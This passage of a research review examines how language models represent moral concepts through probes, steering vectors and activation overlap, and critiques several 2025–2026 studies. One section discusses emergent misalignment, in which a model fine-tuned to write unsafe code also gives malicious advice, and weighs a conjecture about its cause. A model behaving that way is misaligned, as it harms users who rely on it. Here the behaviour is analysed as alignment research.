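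They also tested whether the activations reflect degrees of wrongness, as when people consider a killing a more typical harm than a slap. Within each category, they correlated an action's similarity to the category average with its human rating. Even at the best layer, the correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55, though it was usually higher for vices than for virtues. Similarity to these averages would therefore be a poor measure even of how good or bad an action is.

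### Features behind the foundations

Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the foundations down further in four models. At every fourth layer, they selected the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 labelled the features, and human reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of the labels.

Some features fit their foundation well, such as one for graphic descriptions of suffering, which they assigned to care. Others seem to concern topics with no obvious moral content. One authority feature in a Llama model is for mentions of assistants and their job titles, and a fairness feature concerns the quality of scientific studies. They cite another feature as evidence that care divides into physical suffering and emotional distress, but in their own list of features they describe it as concerning organisational management and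 assign it to authority. They could not confidently assign any feature to loyalty.

A high cosine similarity with a foundation's vector therefore doesn't show that a feature represents a moral concept. The vector reflects whatever distinguishes the foundation's vignettes from those about conventions, including their subject matter. Likewise, a feature selected because it aligned with a manipulation vector could represent salesmen rather than manipulation.

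### Steering one concern

To test whether the models use these directions, Yu and colleagues steered each model while it rated statements on a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, there was a layer where adding the vector raised the matching score and subtracting it lowered the score, in a nearly straight line. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small push in almost any direction should have a nearly linear effect, and with dozens of layers to choose from, some will move the score the right way. The most important comparison is therefore with the effect of random vectors.

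In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the combined directions of the ten selected features affected the questionnaire scores at least as strongly as steering with the ordinary vector. For authority and loyalty in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, where the ordinary vectors had weak effects, the features worked noticeably better. But they also lowered that model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test by up to 3.45 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary vector at the same strength. In the other three models, the features lowered accuracy by no more than 1.3 points.

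These results show that the vectors have some causal influence, but not that they affect each moral concern separately, because the results cover only the score that matched each vector. A vector that made the model choose higher numbers for everything could raise the care score just as much as a true care vector would. Yu and colleagues partly checked for this by steering from authority towards care and measuring other values, such as benevolence and conformity, on a separate questionnaire. They adjusted those scores for any general tendency to give high ratings. The values moved in the expected direction in 76 per cent of cases, against about half by chance, although several of the measures overlap. Political ideology moved as expected in only 4 of 14 models.

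Hu and colleagues also measured how steering toward one foundation affected the others. For each foundation, they steered with a vector equal to the mean for the virtue minus the mean for the vice, and measured the result with their ten-class probe. The care vector raised the probability of care by 0.11 and lowered that of harm by 0.12. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of authority's virtue, and every vector lowered the probability of degradation. A shared good–bad component would explain these effects, but it is not the only explanation, because the ten probabilities must sum to 1, so raising some lowers others.

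The steered text doesn't show whether the model separates kinds of moral concern. GPT-5 judged whether each completion was virtuous, vicious or neutral, and strong steering raised the virtuous share from 65 to 92 per cent for care and from 58 to 61 per cent for loyalty. But GPT-5 didn't record which virtue a completion expressed, so steering towards general decency could have scored just as well. When Hu and colleagues injected the vectors into the model and asked it to name the concept, it described the authority vector as justice and the sanctity vector as doing good and avoiding harm. Those answers suggest the vectors encode a good deal of general moral approval.

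### When the distinctions appear in training

Models seem to acquire these distinctions from ordinary text, before developers train them to behave well. Yu and colleagues found the moral foundations in all seven base models. Further training strengthened the separation of care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

Reblitz-Richardson tracked the probes across 37 training snapshots of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Before training, the probes performed at chance and the average cosine between their directions was 0.06. By step 5,000 they were 97 per cent accurate and the cosine had reached 0.34. It then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. One interpretation is that the model first learns to recognise moral content in general and then gradually distinguishes its kinds. The decline fits this well. The early rise is harder to interpret, because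 a probe that barely works has a noisy direction, which pulls the cosine towards zero. The cosine may have risen simply because the probes were improving.

### When two concerns conflict

Real cases often involve more than one foundation. Ruth's lie is a form of cheating, but if her father is a dangerous driver, it may also protect people from harm. Reblitz-Richardson examined such conflicts with 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony.

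If the model represented this dilemma as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane of the care and authority directions. On average, only 11.8 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4 per cent for planes of unrelated foundations and 0.1 per cent for random directions. Directions were also more similar between dilemmas that shared a foundation (average cosine 0.27) than between those that did not (0.20). The larger OLMo model gave similar results.

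A dilemma's direction is therefore only partly a sum of its foundations' directions. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the remainder represents the conflict itself, but style and noise could also explain it. The dilemmas are brief narratives, while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and the report attributes part of the difference between their directions to style. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs of sentences, and almost all the noise in its direction would fall outside any given plane, including the one defined by its foundations' directions.

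The result still matters for concepts that researchers might hope to build from simpler ones. For example, they could not assume that adding a vector for influence to a vector for dishonesty would produce the model's representation of manipulation.

### Overlap between ethical outlooks

A model can separate two concepts even when they appear to overlap heavily. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied statements by imagined people with different ethical, political and personality profiles. The five ethical profiles were virtue ethics, deontology, cultural relativism, utilitarianism and moral nihilism. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and moral nihilists hold that nothing is right or wrong.

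For each ethical, political and personality profile, Cintas and colleagues searched the 4,096 numbers in Llama 3's last layer for those that took unusual values on statements matching the profile. All five ethical profiles shared 719 of these numbers (17.55 per cent of the layer), while four political profiles shared 9.42 per cent and five personality traits shared 7.62 per cent. Each ethical profile had only 15 to 57 numbers unique to it. The abstract gives moral nihilism and utilitarianism as an example of overlapping activations, which is surprising because the two views disagree about whether morality exists.

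However, two concepts can change the same numbers in different patterns. If one concept raises two numbers by 3 and 1 and another raises them by 1 and 3, the overlap is complete, but the cosine is only 0.6 and a probe could easily distinguish the concepts. Something like this seems to have happened here. When the method picked out one ethical profile from the rest, 96 per cent of its selections for moral nihilism were correct, as were 93 per cent for utilitarianism. These were the highest figures among the five profiles, though the method found only half of the utilitarian statements. Counting shared numbers, or shared sparse autoencoder features, is therefore a poor way to decide whether a model merges two concepts.

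### A harder test with one topic

Moral foundations are much easier to tell apart than near-synonyms because they differ so much in topic. Stories about sanctity mention temples and altars, while stories about loyalty mention teams and nations, so a probe can separate them by topic without detecting what is wrong in either. Loyalty and authority, which both concern a person's duties to a group, were hard to tell apart in two of the studies, and persuasion and manipulation have even more in common. So a model could have many distinct moral directions and still represent Ruth's two dinners almost identically.

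A better test would keep the people and the topic the same across different kinds of wrong. For example, Ruth could mock her father's eyesight, lie to him about the optician, tell a hostile neighbour what he told her in confidence, or take the car after he had forbidden it. These acts correspond to harm, cheating, betrayal and subversion, respectively. Each would need an innocent counterpart, and raters would have to match the four wrongs for severity. If a probe trained on ordinary vignettes could still identify each kind of wrong, neither the topic nor a single good–bad axis would explain its success.

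## Does overlap between concepts go with wrong judgments?

The moral directions in the last section overlapped to varying degrees, but overlap doesn't have to cause mistakes. In model A, the directions for persuasion and manipulation nearly coincided, yet a probe could distinguish the two concepts, and the later layers of another model might also distinguish them. To find out whether overlap goes with errors, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Two studies from 2026 come close to this, one on moral, grammatical and economic value and the other on five ethical theories, but neither used near-synonyms.

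### Good deeds, good grammar and good watches

Cho and colleagues tested whether models confuse distinct senses of "good", as in a good deed, a grammatical sentence and an expensive watch. They started with 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. They wrote each in four versions, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more, for a total of 68 sentences. A second set of 68 kept the actions but added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the narrator donating a kidney notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

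One group of people rated the morality of the first set's sentences from −10 to 10, and another group rated their grammar. The two ratings correlated at only 0.05, so a much higher correlation in a model's ratings suggests that one kind of value is distorting its judgment of the other. For the second set, the standard was the retail price, which also correlated with morality at 0.05. But nobody asked people to price the objects in these stories, so we don't know whether a crime in the story would affect the prices they gave.

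The table gives correlations for some of the models. The first two columns of figures are for the models' grammar ratings, and the last two are for their price ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
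| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the story far more closely than the price of the object. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for this model, such as 0.24 instead of 0.30.) The model's grammar ratings mostly followed grammar, but some were badly wrong. It gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which people rated 8.22. It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages, which people rated 4.95.

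The effects vary widely between models, and size explains almost none of the variation. The number of parameters had a correlation of 0.03 with the grammar effect and −0.08 with the price effect. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.4 Nano each have one confusion without the other. Cho and colleagues report that the grammar effect appears in most open-weight models but not in closed ones. But GPT-3.5 is closed and has the largest grammar effect of any chat model they tested, while the open GPT-OSS 20B has almost none, so the difference probably comes from training rather than from whether the weights are open.

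GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show no sign of either confusion. Cho and colleagues suggest that such models may still have entangled representations that later processing corrects. Their evidence is that OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search, show the overlap. This is weak evidence about the chat models, because an embedding model is a separate network.

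### Confused concepts or a confusing question?

A model could fail this test by misunderstanding the question. The price prompt was to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", which a model might take partly as a request to rate the deed. Adding a definition of economic value as market price, independent of moral connotations, left a significant correlation in only 5 of the 19 affected models. OLMo's correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01. The definition of grammaticality didn't mention morality and helped less, leaving 6 of 11 models affected. Example ratings hardly helped, and they strengthened the grammar effect in 10 of the 11.

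Having the models reason step by step before rating was the most effective change. It removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and the price effect in 15 of 19. Because the same model can make or avoid the error depending on the prompt, any overlap it has learned is not enough by itself to produce the wrong answer.

Moral goodness also tends to go with pleasantness and with ordinary wording. To test pleasantness, Cho and colleagues wrote morally neutral scenes, such as sinking into a hot bath or finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. On average, pleasantness affected grammar ratings about half as much as morality did. The results for price were mixed, and the most problematic came from the main example, Qwen2.5 7B, whose price ratings correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

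They then paired immoral acts with pleasant details and moral acts with unpleasant ones. After they adjusted for pleasantness, Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings still correlated with its price ratings (0.46) and its grammar ratings (0.30). Morality therefore seems to have an effect of its own, although it still correlated with pleasantness in the new sets (0.57 and 0.67), according to ratings from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Rare wording is a less likely explanation, because adjusting for each sentence's probability under Qwen2.5 7B left the grammar effect intact.

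### Overlap in the activations

To look inside the models, Cho and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors from separate texts. The morality vector contrasts 48 good acts with 48 bad ones, the grammar vector contrasts correct sentences with incorrect ones, and the price vector contrasts items such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. They projected the 68 sentences of each set onto two vectors and correlated the projections. This differs from measuring cosine similarity, because the projections correlate even for perpendicular vectors if moral content moves a sentence along both.

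In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the projections for morality and grammar peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. The highest positive correlation between those for morality and price was 0.37. The base versions of three models also showed significant correlations on both sets, so training to follow instructions can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that pretraining contributes because people use the word "good" for all these kinds of value.

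The price results fit the models' errors only at some layers. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections for morality and price had a correlation of −0.80, so better deeds tended to have lower price readouts, even though the model's price ratings were higher for better deeds. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had negative correlations in their middle layers. An experimenter who looked only at those layers would have predicted the opposite error.

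The influence is mostly from morality to grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and were no more sensitive to grammar than people's were. The activations fit this pattern less well. Grammatical errors had no significant effect on the morality projection at layer 21, but they did in each of the next seven layers. Cho and colleagues suggest that training emphasises morality more than other kinds of value. Or the moral differences may have been more striking than the others, since the actions ranged from saving a stranger's life to mass murder. Repeating the test with petty wrongs would help to decide between these explanations.

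If overlap causes the errors, models with more overlap should make more of them. The appendices contain some evidence on this, which doesn't fit that prediction well. In Qwen3 14B, the morality of a sentence significantly affected the grammar projection at the layer selected for analysis, but not the model's grammar ratings, which correlated with people's at 0.96. For price, the same model showed the reverse. Its price ratings correlated with morality at 0.76, but morality had no significant effect on the price projection at the selected layer. That projection didn't track price either, so the vector may have been poor. The grammar result is harder to dismiss because the grammar projection did track grammar, and it looks like a case of overlap without error.

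### Reversing the moral direction

The best evidence that overlap causes errors comes from an experiment by Cho and colleagues. While Qwen2.5 7B rated prices, they reversed the projection of its activations on the morality vector, a technique called double ablation. At the best layer, the correlation between its ratings and retail prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and the results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. Information along the morality direction therefore seems to interfere with the other judgments.

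It is odd that reversal helps, though. Suppose a price rating is P + 2M, where P is a price signal and M is an unrelated moral signal with the same variance. The correlation between the rating and P is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If a single direction carries all of 2M, removing it (single ablation) leaves P and a perfect correlation. Reversing it (double ablation) gives P − 2M, and the correlation is still 0.45. In this simple example, single ablation should have raised the correlation and double ablation should have left it unchanged.

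The results are different if two directions carry M each and the experimenter finds only one. Removing that one leaves P + M, with a correlation of 0.71. Reversing it gives P − M + M, or P, because the reversed signal cancels the missed one. Cho and colleagues also raise redundancy as a possible reason single ablation was unreliable, and another of their results supports it. Double ablation lowered the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and human norms only from 0.92 to 0.68. If the direction had carried all the moral information behind those ratings, reversing it should have made the correlation strongly negative.

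If this is right, the improvement depends on the reversed signal happening to balance the signal that remained. That would be evidence that moral information influences price ratings, but not that the closeness of the two vectors causes this influence. Reversing the price vector had no effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to how poor those ratings already were, but it could also mean that the model doesn't use that vector to rate prices. In that case, the vector's overlap with the morality vector wouldn't explain the errors. Reversing random directions during price ratings would be a useful control.

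### A proposed link to emergent misalignment

Cho and colleagues conjecture that entangled values could explain emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, also behaves badly in other ways, such as giving malicious advice. They suggest that the fine-tuning shifts or flips a value axis that overlaps with others, so the change spreads to them. This fits earlier findings that the various bad behaviours share a subspace of activations.

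They haven't tested the conjecture, and their own experiments raise a difficulty for it. Morality distorted judgments of grammar and price, but grammar and price had little effect on moral judgments. If a model treats unsafe code mainly as low-quality code, the change would have to spread from quality to morality, which is the direction where they found little influence. The conjecture is more plausible if the model treats unsafe code as a wrong done to the user, but then the fine-tuning acts on morality directly and there is less for entanglement to explain. One test would be to fine-tune models on harmless but ungrammatical text. If the conjecture is right, the models with the strongest entanglement should also become worse morally.

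### Probes for five ethical theories

Ethical theories are closer in meaning to one another than morality is to price. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained linear probes on six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The scenarios came from the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets for deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism, virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality. They reasoned that if a model had only a good–bad axis, a probe trained on one theory should work on the others.

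Probes trained on one kind of moral judgment transferred unevenly to others. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology classified 67 per cent of virtue scenarios correctly, while one trained on commonsense morality classified 51 per cent of justice scenarios correctly, which is about chance. The probes' confidence remained high even when they failed.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to one dimension, but their virtue and utilitarian prompts asked questions too different to support this. The virtue prompts asked whether a trait describes a person's behaviour, so the right answer can be yes for a vice. The utilitarian prompts asked which of two scenarios is preferable, and the better one was randomly placed as option A or B. A probe that detected goodness perfectly could fail on both, so a model with a single good–bad axis might produce the same uneven transfer.

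They then asked whether disagreement between two probes goes with unstable answers. Let p_d and p_u be the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes assign to the positive answer. Each probe's confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|, and the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

If the probes give 0.95 and 0.10, their confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If the second probe gives 0.45 instead, its confidence is only 0.1 and the score falls to 0.05. The formula is meant to pick out confident disagreement. But the two probes were trained on differently worded questions, so at least one of them is usually applied to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, and the probes were overconfident on such prompts. A high score may therefore reflect an error in one probe rather than two opposing judgments in the model.

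Each model answered each of the scenarios with high and low conflict scores ten times, at a setting that makes its choices more random. Xu and colleagues measured instability as the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly between A and B.

| Model | Correlation of conflict and instability | 95% interval | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 62 |
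| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 200 |

These correlations account for 8 to 13 per cent of the variation in instability. They would probably be lower across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle of a range tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of 200 scenarios yielded usable choices. An answer can also be unstable without being wrong, since a real dilemma may have no right answer.

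Xu and colleagues ran further checks after submitting the paper. The probes' predictions on paraphrased scenarios agreed poorly with their predictions on the original ones, so the probes depended partly on the benchmark's wording. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed their preference for option A or B but did not improve their ethical accuracy. The researchers also had not controlled for difficulty. A hard or ambiguous scenario might make probes disagree and answers vary even if neither causes the other.

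The steering result suggests that the probes partly detected which letter the model was about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that reason step by step. Just before the text mentioned a wrong option, a readout meant to detect the final answer indicated that option instead. It identified the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 18.6 per cent baseline.

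### Readable but unused

Conversely, a model may separate two concepts internally and still give answers that ignore the difference. In an extreme case, reported in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others had one edit that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent. Yet a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for kinds of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

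Most of this information also reached the output. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives each possible token a score called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" and called the difference the margin. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model still always answered "yes" because every margin was above zero, on average by 4.6 standard deviations. Subtracting one constant from every margin raised the model's accuracy to 81 per cent, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect.

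The same fault could make a model seem to confuse persuasion with manipulation. Suppose we ask whether a story contains manipulation, and the margin averages 3 for manipulative stories and 1 for honest persuasion, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is 0.92, so the model separates the concepts well. But it answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, so it wrongly says "yes" to 84 per cent of the honest stories. Moving the threshold to 2 would make it right 84 per cent of the time on both kinds. GPT-4o called nearly three quarters of harmless film dialogues manipulative. It may have had a threshold problem, an overlap problem or both, and we can't tell which from its error rates alone.

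Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for uninformative answers. If the margin separates the cases, the threshold is wrong. If only a probe separates them, the information is in the model but its output doesn't reflect it. If neither does, there is no sign that the model has the information in a form a linear probe can read. In their logic task, the threshold was the main problem, and the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. In a task about following short paths on a grid, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the model did have some information that its output didn't reflect.

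Other studies have reached different conclusions about how much hidden information there is. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean activation for wrong answers from that for right ones, using only 50 questions. They chose whichever answer had the highest projection on the resulting direction. On science questions, this was right 45 to 80 per cent of the time in five models, while choosing the answer whose wording the model found most likely was right 35 to 48 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, using the direction was right more often by 38 to 52 percentage points. But the likelihood of a wording is a poor guide to what a model would answer if asked. Armstrong and colleagues also had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and used the direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was right 35.3 per cent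 of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the model's default answer. They attribute this failure to the format of the answers, which were longer and more varied than those used to compute the direction.

Two studies of error detection also found that activations add little. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points. But *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text output, especially for less common statistics. How much activations add may depend on how well a model can put the information into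 words, since naming an option is easier than accurately stating an obscure statistic.

Legal concepts are closer to persuasion and manipulation, because applying them takes judgment about a story. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) tested 26 factors that legal experts defined to describe the facts of cases. Classifiers could detect all 26 from the activations of three models as they processed passages of legal text. This is encouraging for anyone looking for fine distinctions inside a model. But the classifiers predicted what a passage expresses, not how the model would decide the case, so a model could represent a factor and still give it no weight in its verdict.

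### What would show that overlap causes errors

To show that overlap causes wrong judgments, a researcher has to link a measurement of overlap inside a model to the model's mistakes, then change the overlap and see whether the mistakes change. The table lists what this requires and how much of it exists.

| Requirement | Existing evidence |
|---|---|
| Cases in which people's ratings of the two concepts are unrelated | Available for morality and grammar, but not for any near-synonymous pair |
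| Errors that remain after correcting the threshold and clarifying the question | Partly available, since definitions and step-by-step reasoning remove many of the errors |
| Greater overlap in the models, or on the stories, that produce more errors | Not tested directly, and Qwen3 14B seems to be a counterexample |
| Fewer errors after an intervention that reduces the overlap and leaves both concepts intact | Partly available, since reversing the morality direction improved price ratings but damaged moral ones |

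Manipulation and wrongness would be a good pair to start with, because people often condemn manipulation but can also recognise a kind lie as manipulative. Suppose Ruth's father has nearly hit a child while driving and won't discuss it, so she invents the optician's warning. Many people would call this manipulative but not very wrong. Now suppose she wants his garage for a tenant and persuades him using only true and relevant reasons, while planning to keep all the rent. That is selfish but not manipulative, at least on accounts that require deception or pressure.

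If a model's judgments of manipulation depend too much on wrongness, it should miss the manipulation in the first story and wrongly find some in the second. Too low a threshold for calling something manipulative would also produce false alarms on the second story, but it would reduce misses on the first. A model that often makes both errors is therefore a better candidate for entanglement than one that only raises false alarms. The experimenter could then check whether the models that make both errors most often also have the most closely correlated projections for manipulation and wrongness.

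## Does overlap predict the side effects of steering?

Steering one concept also changes the readout on any concept whose direction is close, at least at the layer where the steering happens. A step of length 1 along one direction changes the readout on another by exactly their cosine, so a step towards manipulation raised the persuasion readout by 0.88 in the toy model. But later layers transform the activation, and they may make little use of much of this change or use it for something else. Only experiments can show whether the cosine also predicts changes in the text a model writes.

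### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) test most directly whether overlap predicts side effects, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and the use of analogies, in Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour when used for steering, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

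They then steered each model while it answered 96 prompts, from vague requests ("Book me a flight") to angry complaints about a crashing app. For each prompt, they used five steering strengths, all too weak to make the text incoherent, and collected four answers at each. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. The average slope across prompts fills one cell of a "cross-effect matrix", whose rows are the steered behaviours and whose columns are the measured ones.

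To decide which effects were real, they compared each average slope M with its standard error:

t = M / (s / √96)

Here s is the standard deviation of the slopes across prompts. With thousands of cells, many would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5 per cent. It ranks all n p-values from smallest to largest and counts the first k as significant, where k is the highest rank with a p-value of at most 0.05k/n. In the smaller Gemma model, 1,124 of 3,432 cells passed, so the p-value cut-off was about 0.016 and about 56 of those effects could be false positives.

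Across the three models, 33 to 50 per cent of the cells passed. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points in a small control experiment. The accuracy of the scores is less certain. A second judge model from another family ranked answers similarly, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four.

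A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix of side effects. At one end the model elaborates, with more examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions, and at the other it is terse. In a test of persuasion and manipulation, a vector that only made the model elaborate could raise both scores, because a longer message has room for more good reasons and more tricks. Experimenters should therefore check whether an effect remains among texts of similar length, although length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the effects in this study.

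### Why cosine similarity misses so much

Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent did so with opposite signs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If closeness caused these side effects, they should have the same sign both ways, since each direction is exactly as close to the other. The opposite-sign pairs are not just noise, because all 39 in the smaller Gemma model held up in a stricter test of both effects together, as did 89 of 90 in the larger one and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

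No symmetric measure can predict both effects in these pairs. The cosine of u with v equals the cosine of v with u, so a prediction based only on the cosine must be the same for both effects and will get at least one sign wrong.

A model with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number controls how much detail an answer contains and the second how much doubt it expresses. The vector for thoroughness is (0.8, 0.6), perhaps because thorough answers in the training prompts included caveats. The vector for disclosing uncertainty is (−0.6, 0.8), because the uncertain answers were short. If judges score thoroughness by detail and uncertainty by doubt, a step of length 1 towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty score by 0.6, and an equal step towards uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 0.6. The cosine between the two vectors is 0, so it predicts neither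 effect.

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts side effects in real models. They fitted a line relating the two, leaving out one behaviour at a time, and used it to predict the side effects involving that behaviour. Raw cosine similarity explained 6 per cent of the variation in the smaller Gemma model, 1 per cent in the larger one and 19 per cent in Qwen. The best variant they tried explained 23 per cent. It used whitening, which gives less weight to directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot. But whitening helped only in the Gemma models, and a developer could not have known this without first measuring the side effects.

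Asymmetry is only part of the reason. A square matrix of effects splits into a symmetric part, where each cell is the average of the effects two behaviours have on each other, and an antisymmetric remainder. In these matrices, the symmetric part made up 59 to 65 per cent of the total squared effects, including each behaviour's effect on itself. A perfect symmetric measure could capture all of that part. Cosine similarity explained much less, so it is also a poor guide to the symmetric part.

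### Forecasting with a map and a probe

Ong and colleagues built a better forecast that requires no steering. From each model they collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers and recorded the activations at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later. They fitted a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. For each behaviour j, they also trained a probe r_j to predict the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

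(W v_i) · r_j

The map W carries the steering vector v_i forward through the model, and the probe estimates how much of behaviour j it would add. Sadeghi and Becker found that a behaviour's probe can point in a different direction from its steering vector, so swapping i and j changes the forecast. In the example with detail and doubt, the probes are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for uncertainty. If W leaves the vectors unchanged, the formula correctly gives +0.6 and −0.6.

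The table compares ways to predict the side effects of steering a behaviour before anyone has steered it. Each figure is the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, counting only behaviours the probes could detect reliably.

| Basis of the forecast | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
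| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured side effects of the behaviour with the closest vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

For newly measured behaviours, the map and probe reached correlations of 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37, compared with 0.20, 0.14 and 0.23 for raw cosine similarity. These are real improvements but still far below the limit. The probes seem to be the main weakness. When the researchers steered the models and applied the probes to the resulting activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, so a perfect map would add little.

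The method also ranks side effects better than its rivals, but it is not clearly better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the tenth of cells with the largest forecasts, it predicted the sign correctly 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine similarity was right 66 to 75 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The method's largest forecasts included only about a fifth of the largest real effects, but they had the right sign for at least 90 per cent of those.

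### Are near-synonyms a special case?

Similarity in meaning predicted the side effects of steering less well than similarity in direction, as the first row of the table shows. However, few of the 67 behaviours are near-synonyms, and no near-synonymous pair differs in moral standing. For example, two of the closest behaviours are attaching named sources to factual claims and pointing out where factual claims come from, and both are good practice.

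Cosine similarity may predict side effects best for near-synonyms. If the vectors for persuasion and manipulation had a cosine of 1, steering with either at equal strength would produce the same text. At a cosine of 0.88, two vectors of length 1 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.88), or about 0.49, which leaves some room for different effects. Pairs with cosines that high may have been rare in this study, in which case we can learn little about such pairs from its low overall figures.

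The fifth row of the table supports this. That forecast copied the side effects of the behaviour with the most similar steering vector, and it did better than the map and probe. Behaviours with similar vectors therefore tend to affect other behaviours in similar ways, even though the cosine between their vectors poorly predicts how they affect each other. If steering for manipulation made a model more verbose and less cautious, steering for persuasion would probably do the same if its vector were similar.

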